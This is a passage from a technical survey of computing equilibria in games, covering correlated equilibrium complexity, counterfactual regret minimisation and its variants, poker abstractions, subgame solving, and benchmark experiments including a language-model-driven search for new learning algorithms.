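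Players can also reach an approximate correlated equilibrium through learning, without solving the linear program. A player's *swap regret* is how much better she would have done in hindsight by applying one replacement rule throughout, such as "whenever I used plan 5, use plan 9 instead". Ordinary regret compares her results only with those of using a single plan in every round. If every player's average swap regret is at most ε, the record of their joint play is a correlated equilibrium with error at most ε. The standard algorithms for reducing swap regret need at least as many rounds as there are plans, so they are impractical when a player has a billion plans.

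In 2023 Binghui Peng and Aviad Rubinstein, and independently Yuval Dagan, Constantinos Daskalakis, Maxwell Fishelson and Noah Golowich, reduced this to a power of the logarithm of the number of plans. Their method runs copies of an ordinary learning algorithm at different speeds. One copy revises its strategy every round, another every $M$ rounds, another every $M^2$, and so on for about $1/\varepsilon$ levels. In each round, the player follows a randomly chosen copy.

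While a slow copy keeps its strategy fixed, the next faster copy learns to do nearly as well as the best fixed strategy for that period. So replacing the slow copy's strategy gains at most about the faster copy's payoff minus the slow copy's. Summed over all levels, these differences cancel except for the gap between the fastest and slowest copies, which is at most 1. Averaged over $1/\varepsilon$ levels, the gain is at most about $\varepsilon$.

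This gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed ε, but each extra level multiplies the number of rounds by $M$. Halving ε therefore roughly squares the number of rounds. With a billion plans and ε = 0.1, the argument above requires more than $10^{50}$ rounds.

No learning method can do much better at high accuracy. In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026), Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues proved that, for some ε that shrinks polynomially with the size of the tree, even a learner with unlimited computing power needs exponentially many rounds to get its swap regret down to ε. Their result leaves open whether an algorithm that sees the whole game could compute an equilibrium directly.

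#### An upper bound from Nash equilibrium

Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so computing a normal-form correlated equilibrium in a two-player extensive-form game was already known to be in PPAD. This argument doesn't carry over to three or more players, because exact Nash equilibria may then need irrational probabilities. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), working interactively with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, extended the result to any number of players in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*. Their algorithm finds an extremely accurate approximate Nash equilibrium, which is a PPAD problem, then compresses it into a short list of combinations of plans without changing any player's gain from disobeying.

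The last step adjusts the probabilities on that list to make the equilibrium exact. For a list of limited length, the smallest achievable gain from disobeying is either zero or at least some tiny amount that we can calculate from the game's payoffs and chance probabilities. If the approximate equilibrium's error is below that amount, an exact equilibrium must exist on the same list, and a linear program finds it. In a game the size of Kuhn poker, the list needs at most 85 of the 4,096 pairs of plans.

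Cheval and colleagues also proved that the problem is PPAD-complete if the output must be a list no longer than a particular length, roughly the square of the tree's size. In their construction, a public coin flip decides whether two players play a hard $r \times r$ game or a matching game with $m$ labels. In the matching game, Alice wants the labels to match and Bob wants them to differ. In equilibrium, neither player's recommendation can reveal anything about the other's label, so all $m^2$ pairs of labels must appear on the list.

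For $r = 10$, $m$ is 8,192 and the list may be at most 0.2% longer than $m^2$. This limit forces the recommendations in the hard game to be nearly independent, so they yield an approximate Nash equilibrium. Whether the problem is hard without a limit on the list remains open.

#### Fixed sets

Hardness proofs for Nash equilibrium encode fixed points. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea using fixed sets. A *fixed set* of a function $f$ is a finite set in which every point is a weighted average of the values of $f$ on the set.

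As in Rubinstein's lower bound, Alice wants her point $x$ close to Bob's point $y$, while Bob wants $y$ close to $f(x)$. Alice's best reply is the average of Bob's possible points given her recommendation, and Bob's is the average of $f(x)$ over Alice's possible points given his. If both follow their recommendations, every point recommended to Alice is an average of values of $f$, so her points form a fixed set.

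A fixed set need not contain a fixed point. If $f(x) = 1 - x$ on the numbers from 0 to 1, then $\{0, 1\}$ is a fixed set, but the only fixed point is 1/2. The proof avoids this by replacing $f$ with a function that moves each point a small part of the way towards $f(x)$. In this example, the only fixed set of any such function is $\{1/2\}$. In general, the proof combines several step sizes in one function and shows that any small enough fixed set of that function contains an approximate fixed point of $f$.

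In *polytope games*, where linear constraints define each player's strategies, this makes it PPAD-hard to find a sufficiently accurate correlated equilibrium given as a polynomially long list of combinations. The hardness proof doesn't cover realisation plans in game trees, whose linear constraints are of a special kind. The hardness also depends on the accuracy required, because listing $x$, $f(x)$, $f(f(x))$ and so on for about $1/\varepsilon$ steps gives a fixed set with error $\varepsilon$.

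### Restricting the ways to deviate

Researchers can also make the problem easier by allowing only some replacement rules. For a set of rules $\Phi$, a *Φ-equilibrium* is a distribution in which no player gains by applying a rule from $\Phi$ to her recommendations. If $\Phi$ contains every rule, this is the ordinary correlated equilibrium. If $\Phi$ contains only the rules that always use the same strategy, it is the coarse correlated equilibrium.

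*Linear correlated equilibrium* lies in between. We write a plan as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each sequence of the player's own moves, and allow only rules that are linear in those entries. In Kuhn poker, "always check with the Queen, and call a bet with it exactly when the plan is to bet with the Jack" is a linear rule. If the rule also depended on the plan for the King, it would multiply two of the entries and so have degree two.

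Every linear correlated equilibrium is also an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, and polynomial-time algorithms exist for finding linear correlated equilibria and for learning them through play. Polynomial-time algorithms also exist for rules of any fixed degree. Anagnostides and colleagues' results on swap regret show that this cannot be extended to arbitrary rules, at least through learning.

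The table covers game trees with perfect recall, private chance moves and any number of players.

| Equilibrium | When a player may deviate | Finding one | Deciding whether one with a given total payoff exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | After seeing her whole plan | In PPAD; polynomial time for fixed ε | EXPTIME-hard |
| Extensive-form | After hearing each move | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
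| Coarse | Before hearing anything | Polynomial time | NP-complete |

### Stochastic games

In a stochastic game, the simplest kind of equilibrium is *stationary*, meaning that the mediator uses the same distribution every time the game returns to a state. Daskalakis, Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved in 2022 that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard when there are only two players and they take turns. Correlation doesn't help in these games because only one player acts in each state, so the problem amounts to finding a stationary Nash equilibrium.

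Equilibria whose strategies can depend on the round are easier to compute than stationary ones. With a discount factor of 1/2 and payoffs between 0 and 1, everything after the first ten rounds is worth at most 0.002, so we can cut the game off there. Starting from the last round, we compute a coarse correlated equilibrium for each state, use its average payoffs as the value of reaching that state, and move back one round. A stationary equilibrium uses the same strategies in every round, so there is no last round to start from, and the values we assign to the states must match the payoffs the equilibrium produces.

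Players can also learn such equilibria without knowing the rules of the game. In *V-learning*, by Chi Jin and colleagues, each player estimates her future payoff for every state and round, and adjusts her actions using only her own rewards. The number of games needed grows with the largest number of actions any one player has, rather than with the number of joint actions.

Working backwards fails if players see their whole plan in advance. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, give an example in which Alice can stop and receive 5/4, or continue to a game where she and Bob must coordinate. One way of coordinating gives Alice 2 and Bob 1, the other gives Alice 1 and Bob 2, and a mismatch gives both nothing. If the mediator chooses between the two ways with a fair coin, Alice expects 3/2 from continuing, so she should continue. But if her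 plan reveals that the coin favoured Bob, she expects only 1 from continuing, so she stops.

Their solution is to use only correlated equilibria in which every recommendation a player might hear gives her the same average payoff. Then she can't use early knowledge of the plan to decide which states to avoid. The algorithm tries every combination of such constant payoffs on a fine grid and solves a linear program for each. With a grid spacing of 0.01, this takes about 10,000 programs per state and round for two players but about $10^{20}$ for ten. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-hard with many players if the mediator draws recommendations independently in each state. The method also requires every player to see the current state, so it doesn't extend to game trees with hidden information.

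### Whether correlation needs a mediator

The main practical objection to correlated equilibrium is that it needs a mediator whom everyone trusts, whereas players can carry out a Nash equilibrium by randomizing privately. The mediator doesn't have to recommend actions, however. Forges and Ray describe Aumann's original device, which draws A, B or C with equal probability and tells one player only whether it drew A and the other only whether it drew C. In Chicken, if Alice dares on A, Bob dares on C and both otherwise yield, they get the scheme that gives each an expected payoff of 5. Any shared event that the players observe differently could replace the device if it had the right probabilities and the players agreed on what it meant.

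Players who learn from experience can produce correlation on their own. If they all keep their swap regret low, the frequencies of their joint actions approach a correlated equilibrium, even though they randomise independently in each round. The correlation arises because everyone reacts to the same history.

This reply works well for small games but less well for large ones. Peng and Rubinstein's *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games* (2024) uses the fact that independent learners who play for $T$ rounds produce a mixture of at most $T$ profiles of independent strategies. Mixtures of only a few such profiles are hard to compute in some game trees, so efficient learners cannot always converge in a few rounds. The exponential lower bound on swap regret also limits any learner that aims for high accuracy.

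Players also can't control which correlated equilibrium they reach by learning, and it may have low payoffs. The equilibrium describes their record of past play, not a strategy they can use next time. To reproduce that record in a single new game, they would have to pick the same past round at random and each play their part of it. V-learning has this problem too, because its players need a shared random seed to carry out the policy they have learned.

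## Algorithms that approach equilibrium through repeated play

The linear program for a two-player zero-sum game grows with the game tree, and two-player limit Texas hold'em has nearly $10^{18}$ states. For games this large, researchers use programs that play against themselves for many rounds, adjusting both strategies to reduce each player's regret.

### Why low regret leads to equilibrium

Suppose player $i$ uses the mixed strategy $x_i^t$ in round $t$. After $T$ rounds, her total regret is

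$$R_i^T = \max_{b}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(b,x_{-i}^t)-u_i(x^t)\big].$$

Her regret *vanishes* if the average $R_i^T/T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. Two folk theorems connect vanishing regret to equilibrium. Farina (2024) gives short proofs of both in *Learning in games*.

As noted earlier, in any game, if every player's average regret goes to zero, their average joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. The proof uses a mediator who picks one of the $T$ rounds at random and draws each player's action from the strategy that player used in that round. Player $i$'s average gain from ignoring the mediator and always playing $b$ is the sum above for that $b$, divided by $T$. This is at most $R_i^T/T$, which goes to zero.

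Having no regret is a weak guarantee. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a player has no regret but could earn 3 per round instead of 2 by replacing each of her two actions with a different one.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies also approach a Nash equilibrium. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the averages of Alice's and Bob's strategies over the $T$ rounds. Alice's payoff is linear in Bob's strategy, so her best fixed strategy would have earned $\max_x x^{\top}\!A\bar y$ per round. Bob's best fixed strategy would have held her to $\min_y \bar x^{\top}\!Ay$. When we add the two regrets, the payoffs they actually received cancel, because Alice's gains were Bob's losses:

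$$\frac{R_A^T+R_B^T}{T} = \max_x x^{\top}\!A\bar y-\min_y \bar x^{\top}\!Ay.$$

Neither player can gain more than the right-hand side by deviating from $(\bar x,\bar y)$, so if both average regrets are at most ε, the average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium.

The cancellation fails in Chicken. Suppose the drivers take turns daring while the other yields. Each averages 4.5, more than the 4 from always yielding or the 3.5 from always daring, so neither has any regret. But each driver's average strategy is to dare half the time, and this pair of strategies is not a Nash equilibrium, because if both drivers play them independently, each gets 3.75 on average and could get 4 by always yielding.

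### Regret matching

In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), Hart and Mas-Colell introduced *regret matching*. Their procedure tracks regrets for each pair of actions and reaches correlated equilibrium. A simpler version keeps one total regret per action and plays only actions with positive totals, each with probability proportional to its total. If no total is positive, it can play any strategy.

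In *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Neller and Lanctot (2013) work through two rounds of rock-paper-scissors. In round 1, Alice plays rock and loses to paper. Paper would have earned her 1 more than rock did, and scissors 2 more. In round 2, she plays scissors and loses to rock.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrets from round 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Strategy for round 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
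| Regrets from round 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total regrets | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Strategy for round 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

To see why regret stays low, we can measure Alice's regret in round 2 against the average payoff of her mixed strategy instead of the payoff of the action she drew. Against rock, the mixture averages −1/3, so her regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 1/3, 4/3 and −2/3. Weighting these by her earlier totals of 0, 1 and 2 gives a sum of $4/3 - 4/3 = 0$. The sum is always zero because her strategy is proportional to the totals, and a strategy's average regret relative to itself is zero.

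Each new list of regrets is at right angles to the list of earlier positive totals, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared length of the totals grows by at most the squared length of the new regrets. Here it grows from 5 to $5 + 7/3$. With $n$ actions and payoffs that span a range $\Delta$, each round adds at most $n\Delta^2$ to the squared length, so the length after $T$ rounds is at most $\Delta\sqrt{nT}$ and the average regret is at most $\Delta\sqrt{n/T}$. In rock-paper-scissors, this guarantees an average regret of at most 0.01 after 120,000 rounds, whatever the opponent does.

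### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A game tree has too many complete plans for a program to store a regret total for each. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which instead runs a separate copy of regret matching at every information set.

Each copy needs a way to score its own moves. The *counterfactual value* of move $a$ at information set $I$ is

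$$v_i(I,a)=\sum_{h\in I}\pi_{-i}(h)\sum_{z}\pi(ha\to z)\,u_i(z).$$

Here $\pi_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that chance and the other players make the moves that lead to history $h$, $z$ runs over the endings of the game, and $\pi(ha\to z)$ is the probability of going from $h$ to $z$ after move $a$ if everyone follows their current strategy. The formula leaves out the player's own probability of reaching $I$ because otherwise a player who currently avoids an information set would give it no weight and might never discover that she should go there.

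Let $v_i(I)$ be the average of $v_i(I,a)$ under the player's current strategy. The regret for a move in one round is $v_i(I,a)-v_i(I)$. Write $R_i^T(I)$ for the largest total of these regrets over the moves at $I$. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that

$$R_i^T\le\sum_I\max\big(R_i^T(I),\,0\big).$$

We can see why by working backwards through the tree. At a player's last decision, the most she could have gained by playing differently is the local regret. At an earlier decision, changing her move there gains at most the local regret, and changing her later moves gains at most the regrets we have already bounded. Adding these bounds back to the start of the game gives the result. The argument relies on perfect recall.

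Since regret matching controls each local term, the average regret over the whole game satisfies

$$\frac{R_i^T}{T}\le\frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt T},$$

where $|\mathcal I_i|$ is the player's number of information sets and $|A|$ is the largest number of moves at any of them. For Kuhn poker, with six information sets per player, the bound guarantees an average regret of 0.01 after about 11.5 million rounds. CFR usually converges much faster than its bound.

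The average strategy at an information set weights each round's strategy by the player's own probability of reaching that set in that round. This is the same as averaging her realisation plans in the sequence form.

#### One update in Kuhn poker

Both players start by choosing every move with probability 1/2. Suppose Bob holds the Queen and Alice has bet. Each deal has probability 1/6, and Alice bets half the time.

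| Alice's card | Weight $\pi_{-i}(h)$ | Bob folds | Bob calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1/12 | −1 | 2 |
| King | 1/12 | −1 | −2 |
| **Counterfactual value** | | −1/6 | 0 |

Bob's current strategy is worth −1/12, so his regret is 1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding. In round 2 he always calls. Alice's updates make her always bet with the Jack and the King, which doubles the weights. Folding is now worth −1/3 and calling 0, so Bob's total regret for folding falls to −5/12 and he keeps calling. In equilibrium he calls only one time in three, which he will learn once Alice stops bluffing against a player who always calls.

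### Faster and cheaper variants

Bob's large negative total for folding makes him slow to adapt. Suppose Alice now bets only with the King, so folding gains him 1/6 per round. He needs three such rounds before his total for folding is positive. *CFR+*, which Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014, replaces negative totals with zero after every round. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the update as

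$$R^{T+1}(I,a)=\max\big(R^T(I,a)+r^{T+1}(I,a),\,0\big),$$

where $r^{T+1}$ is the new round's regret. Under CFR+, Bob's totals after one round are 1/12 for calling and 1/6 for folding, so he immediately starts folding two times in three.

*Discounted* variants, from *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018), shrink older regrets so that early mistakes matter less. For example, Linear CFR gives round $t$ a weight of $t$, so after 100 rounds the first round has 1/5,050 of the total weight instead of 1/100. *Predictive* variants add a guess about the next round's regrets, usually a copy of the latest ones, before choosing a strategy.

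*Monte Carlo CFR* visits only part of the game tree in each round. In *external sampling*, one form of it, the program tries every move for one player but samples one move whenever chance or the opponent acts. It corrects for the probability of sampling each information set, so the estimated regrets are right on average. With 95% probability, total regret is at most about 7.3 times the bound for full CFR, but each round can take far less computation.

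### Neural approximation

Even a table with one entry per move at each information set can be too large to store. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) replaces the table with a neural network. In each round, the program samples parts of the tree and stores the regrets it finds. It then trains a new network to predict each move's average regret from a description of the information set, and applies regret matching to the predictions. A second network learns the average strategy. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) explains that weighting each sample by its round number makes the method approximate Linear CFR.

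For ordinary CFR, the convergence proof covers any two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, and average regret goes to zero. With a network, the proof of Brown and colleagues allows some regret to remain forever. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the memory for samples is large enough, average regret eventually stays, with high probability, below about

$$4\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{|A|\,\delta},$$

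where $\delta$ is how far the network's mean squared error exceeds the smallest achievable error. The authors tested a poker game with over a billion information sets. With half a billion per player and three moves at each, guaranteeing an average regret of 0.01 would require $\delta$ to be about $10^{-23}$. No realistic training run is that accurate, so the theorem can't explain why the method plays well. The proof also takes the network's error as given, and nothing guarantees that training will make it small.

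### Abstraction

*Abstraction*, an older way to shrink a game, merges similar situations and solves the smaller game. *Bounds for Approximate Regret-Matching Algorithms* (2019) describes function approximation, for example with a neural network, as a natural generalisation of abstraction.

Zinkevich and colleagues sorted poker hands into ten groups in each of the four betting rounds, which reduced limit hold'em from $9.17\times10^{17}$ states to $1.65\times10^{12}$. They grouped hands by the expected square of their final chance of winning. Suppose one hand will always end with a 50% chance of winning, while another is equally likely to end as a certain win or a certain loss. Both win half the time, but their expected squares are 0.25 and 0.5, so the method can separate them. A player will want to bet differently with the second hand because she will eventually know whether it has won.

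Programs can also merge bets, for example by allowing only a few bet sizes. Brown and colleagues point out that designing a good abstraction is a circular problem, because knowing which situations are similar requires knowing something about the equilibrium. Some abstractions make players forget earlier cards, in which case the usual regret bound no longer holds. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) includes a game in which CFR would have high regret.

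In 2009 Kevin Waugh and colleagues found that a finer abstraction can produce a more exploitable strategy, although Zinkevich and colleagues had expected that less abstraction would generally give a better one. For example, an abstract game might leave out one of Bob's bets and give Alice only a cautious strategy that always breaks even. A finer abstraction that still leaves out the bet might add a greedy strategy for Alice, which wins 1 against Bob's remaining bets but loses 10 to the missing one. Alice then chooses the greedy strategy in the finer game, and Bob can take 10 from her in the real game.

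This can't happen if the abstraction restricts only Alice. She then chooses the strategy with the best worst case against everything Bob can do in the full game, and giving her more options can't make that worst case worse. But the abstract game must then include all of Bob's information sets, and there are often too many.

A strategy's exploitability within its own abstraction can therefore be misleading. The 2007 program could lose only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand within its abstract game, but this does not limit its losses in full poker. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) gave a faster way to compute a strategy's worst-case loss in a very large game.

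### Safe subgame solving

A program can also refine its strategy during play. It first computes a rough strategy for the whole game, called a *blueprint*, and then solves the part it has reached in more detail. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* describes two poker programs that used sampling methods to compute the blueprint because the game tree was too large to traverse. The subgames were small enough for exact methods.

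Refining a subgame can make a strategy worse, as when Bob always plays rock in the version of rock-paper-scissors where scissors doubles the stakes. *Re-solving*, which Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling proposed in 2014, prevents this. For every private situation the opponent could be in, the program records how much she could win against the blueprint. It then solves a modified subgame in which she can either take that amount or play on. If she can never do better by playing on against the new strategy, that strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint.

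Bob's blueprint of 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors holds Alice to 0 whichever move she has made. Let $r$, $p$ and $s$ be his new probabilities. Alice must gain nothing from having played rock, paper or scissors, which requires

$$2s-p\le0,\qquad r-2s\le0,\qquad 2p-2r\le0.$$

Together these constraints force $r=p=2s$, so the only safe choice is the blueprint itself. In poker they usually leave more room for improvement. The program can also solve a new subgame each time the opponent makes a bet that the abstraction left out, instead of treating the bet as a different size.

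### Average strategies and last strategies

The guarantees so far are for average strategies, and the strategies in individual rounds can keep cycling. In rock-paper-scissors, if Alice favours rock, Bob moves towards paper, Alice then moves towards scissors, and so on. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports that CFR's current strategy diverges in this game, and that regret matching+, the rule inside CFR+, can cycle forever in some games with three actions per player. The predictive version of regret matching+ can cycle too.

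If the strategy in the latest round, called the *last iterate*, converged to equilibrium without averaging, a program wouldn't need to store an average, and a neural method wouldn't need a second network to approximate it.

The instability arises because the same change in regret shifts a player's strategy more when the regret totals are small. If a player has two regret totals of 10, adding 1 to the first changes the strategy from 50–50 to about 52–48. If both totals are 1, the same addition changes it to about 67–33. *Regret Matching+* (2023) found that the totals can shrink in the predictive algorithm, which makes each player's strategy jump around and become harder for the other to predict. In one game where each player has three actions, this slows even the average strategy's convergence to a rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

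*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) fixes this with an algorithm called IREG-PRM+. Each round, the players first work out tentative strategies and use the resulting payoffs as predictions. The algorithm then shifts all of a player's predicted totals by the same amount, chosen so that the prediction doesn't change the length of the list, and as a result the length never falls. The average strategies converge at a rate of $1/T$, so ten times the accuracy takes ten times as many rounds, rather than a hundred times as many.

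They also proved that the best single round so far approaches equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. The result extends to CFR on game trees if some equilibrium uses every move with positive probability. Kuhn poker doesn't meet this condition, because Bob never calls a bet with the Jack.

In experiments, the last iterate converged *linearly*, meaning that each extra digit of accuracy took about the same number of rounds. Li and Huang explained this by proving that the length of the regret totals rises to a finite limit, so the step size also approaches a limit. They proved that the last iterate converges to a single Nash equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game. If the equilibrium is unique and the final step size is small enough, convergence near the equilibrium is linear. They ran 216 random games, and the final step size was small enough in all 184 where they could measure the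 limit precisely.

Their algorithm evaluates payoffs twice per round. *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (2026) instead uses the previous round's payoffs as the prediction. Li and Huang report that this version keeps total regret bounded and approaches the set of equilibria. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) studies linear convergence with one evaluation per round.

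Yang Cai and colleagues proved in 2024 that a broad class of algorithms, which weight all past regrets equally, cannot have a last-iterate convergence rate that holds for every game of a given size. Other methods avoid this limit by restarting from time to time, or by adding a term to the payoffs that makes the game easier to solve but slightly changes its equilibrium.

### What learning is for when players are not pure opponents

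With more than two players, or when interests partly coincide, vanishing regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium. Researchers disagree about what a learning algorithm should aim for in such games. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) argued in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* that the field had mixed up several goals.

One goal of learning is to converge to a Nash equilibrium. If play settles anywhere else, some player has a reason to change, so it is hard to say that everyone has finished learning. Convergence would also explain how players reach an equilibrium, which the theory doesn't. Shoham and colleagues accept learning as a way to compute equilibria, but don't think convergence is a worthwhile goal in itself. A game may have many equilibria, and the PPAD results make it unlikely that any fast procedure finds one in every game.

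Another goal is to earn as much as possible against the opponents who are actually present. Shoham and colleagues note that equilibrium players don't win rock-paper-scissors tournaments. They also give this game, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is always better for the row player in a single round. But if she keeps playing Down, an attentive opponent will play Left, and she gets 2. If she keeps playing Up, he will learn to play Right, and she gets 3. Her regret is then 1 per round, since Down would have earned 4 against Right, yet she earns more than she would by always playing Down, which leaves her with no regret. Regret does not account for how her moves affect her opponent's later play. For the same reason, minimising regret in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma leads to constant defection, although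 two players who reward cooperation and punish defection would both do better.

Earning a high payoff needs a precise definition because no strategy is best against every opponent. Powers and Shoham required an algorithm to do almost as well as possible against a chosen class of opponents, to guarantee nearly its minimax payoff against any others, and to do well against copies of itself. The choice of class matters because an algorithm that exploits opponents with fixed strategies may do badly against opponents that adapt.

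The remaining goal is to describe how people, firms or animals adapt. Here an algorithm succeeds if it matches their behaviour, even when that behaviour earns little or never settles down. Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, approached the debate through models of evolving populations. In the *replicator dynamic*, the share $p_a$ of a population using action $a$ changes at the rate

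$$\dot p_a=p_a\,(u_a-\bar u),$$

where $u_a$ is the action's average payoff and $\bar u$ is the population's. In a population of Chicken players, yielding pays more than daring when fewer than two thirds yield, and less when more do. The population therefore moves towards the mixed equilibrium although nobody calculates it.

Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, replied that only some of the goals matter to economists. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, objected from an AI perspective that game theory is too narrow a framework for all of multi-agent learning. Shoham and colleagues worried that researchers who want to describe behaviour often rush to prove that a learning rule converges before checking that anyone learns that way.

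## Computer experiments on benchmark and simulated games

Regret bounds and hardness proofs describe the worst game of a given size. Experiments test an algorithm on particular games, so the results can depend as much on the choice of games as on the algorithm.

### Generating games to test solvers

In the early 2000s, most tests of Nash equilibrium solvers used games whose payoffs were independent random numbers. Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues (2004) argued in *Run the GAMUT* that these games were a poor test. They searched several hundred books and papers and listed 122 kinds of games that researchers had found interesting. Independent random payoffs almost never produce most of these. In a zero-sum game, for instance, the payoffs in every cell must add up to zero. The paper's program, GAMUT, has 35 generators that produce random examples of particular kinds of games, such as congestion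 games, price competition and the Traveler's Dilemma.

Nudelman and colleagues then tested three solvers. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, for two-player games, moves step by step along a path to an equilibrium. Simplicial subdivision cuts the space of mixed strategies into small cells and follows a path through them. The Govindan–Wilson algorithm changes the payoffs to get a game with a known equilibrium, then gradually restores them while tracking the equilibrium. The test used 22 kinds of games, with 100 examples of each at each size and a 30-minute limit per run. It took about 120 days of processor time.

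Every solver's run time varied enormously between kinds of games of the same size. Some of the variation came from details of the software. For example, simplicial subdivision was fast on the Traveler's Dilemma because the program first deleted inferior actions, which is enough to solve that game. The Govindan–Wilson program skipped this step.

### Searching for small supports

The *support* of a mixed strategy is the set of actions it plays with positive probability. If we know the supports of a two-player equilibrium, the probabilities are easy to find because the conditions on them are linear. Each player must be indifferent between the actions in her support and must not prefer any other action. Finding the supports is hard because a player with 300 actions has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible supports.

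Porter, Nudelman and Shoham (2005), in *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium*, proposed trying small supports of equal size first. If each player has 300 actions, the search first checks whether any of the 90,000 cells of the table is an equilibrium without randomising. It then tries two actions per player, which gives about two billion combinations. To shorten this step, the algorithm fixes two rows for Alice and discards each of Bob's columns that gives him a lower payoff than some other column in both rows. If the payoffs are random, about six of his 300 columns survive on average, which leaves about 19 pairs of columns to check for each pair of rows instead of 44,850.

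Porter and colleagues compared their method with Lemke–Howson on two-player games with 300 actions per player, using 100 games of each kind. Their method had the lower median time on every kind of game, and among the games each solver finished, it was usually ten to a hundred times faster. On games with independent random payoffs, it solved every example with up to 1,000 actions, while Lemke–Howson solved none with more than 600. Lemke–Howson ran on slower numerical software, but they judged that this could not explain the whole gap.

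The method does well because many of these games have very simple equilibria. In a game with random payoffs, each cell has a 1/300 chance of being Alice's best row in its column and the same chance of being Bob's best column in its row. With 90,000 cells, such a game has on average one equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and about 63% of these games have at least one. Porter and colleagues found that many of the structured games had one too. Even Lemke–Howson, which doesn't search for small supports, found equilibria that averaged at most ten actions per player, though the largest used 122.

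This doesn't contradict the PPAD results, because none of GAMUT's generators builds games that simulate a circuit. The tests also can't show that real markets or conflicts have small-support equilibria. Every generator fills in some of its payoffs at random, and Porter and colleagues point out that their algorithms' success partly reflects the kinds of games that researchers study.

In *covariance games*, running time depends heavily on a parameter that sets how strongly the two players' payoffs are correlated. At 0.9, both solvers were fast, but at −0.9, neither solved any game within 30 minutes. For the support search, nearly all of the change happened between −0.3 and 0. At −1, the game is exactly zero-sum and a linear program solves it quickly, so the games that both solvers failed on are close to games that are easy for a different method.

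### Action graphs against payoff tables

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a compact representation saves computing time as well as memory. They ran the same equilibrium algorithms on a payoff table and on an action graph, changing only how the computer calculated average payoffs.

In the coffee-shop game on a five-by-five grid, the payoff table did not fit in memory with more than five players. With 80 players, the action graph needed about two million numbers, while the table would have needed about $10^{115}$. Calculating one player's average payoff in that game took about a second. For very small games the table was faster, because the action-graph method has fixed overhead. The largest game for which an equilibrium was computed had 20 players with 13 actions each, and the computation took 14.3 minutes. The payoff table for that game would have had about $3.8 \times 10^{23}$ entries.

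These games all had the structure that action graphs exploit, and most of their payoffs were random numbers. The experiment shows how much time the representation saves when a game has this structure, but not how often games have it.

### Comparing regret-minimising algorithms

Researchers usually test algorithms for games with hidden information by running them for the same number of iterations and comparing the exploitability of their strategies. Many use *OpenSpiel*, a free software library of games and algorithms that Marc Lanctot and colleagues released in 2019. A common test game is *Leduc poker*, which has six cards, two betting rounds and one shared card. It has 936 information sets, more than the 12 in Kuhn poker but few enough for a computer to calculate exploitability exactly.

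Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, ran such a comparison on 18 games from OpenSpiel and used a language model to invent one of the algorithms they compared. Their system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, keeps a collection of programs. It repeatedly picks a good one, asks the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve the code, runs the result on four small training games, and stores it with its score. The search started from CFR+, and the language model could change how the program adds up regrets, turns them into a strategy and averages the strategies.

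Compared with seven existing versions of CFR, the best program it found had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games after 1,000 rounds. Li and colleagues then removed one part of the program at a time. The table shows how many times higher exploitability became on a typical game.

| Change to the program | Training games | Other games |
|---|---|---|
| Average strategies from round 1, not round 500 | 180,000 | 100 |
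| Discount positive and negative regrets alike | 16,000 | 12 |
| Don't predict the next round's regrets | 11 million | 8 |
| Don't amplify each round's positive regrets | 9 | 1.6 |
| Don't adjust to how much regrets fluctuate | 7 | 1.07 |
| Keep only the first three parts | 6 | 0.76 |

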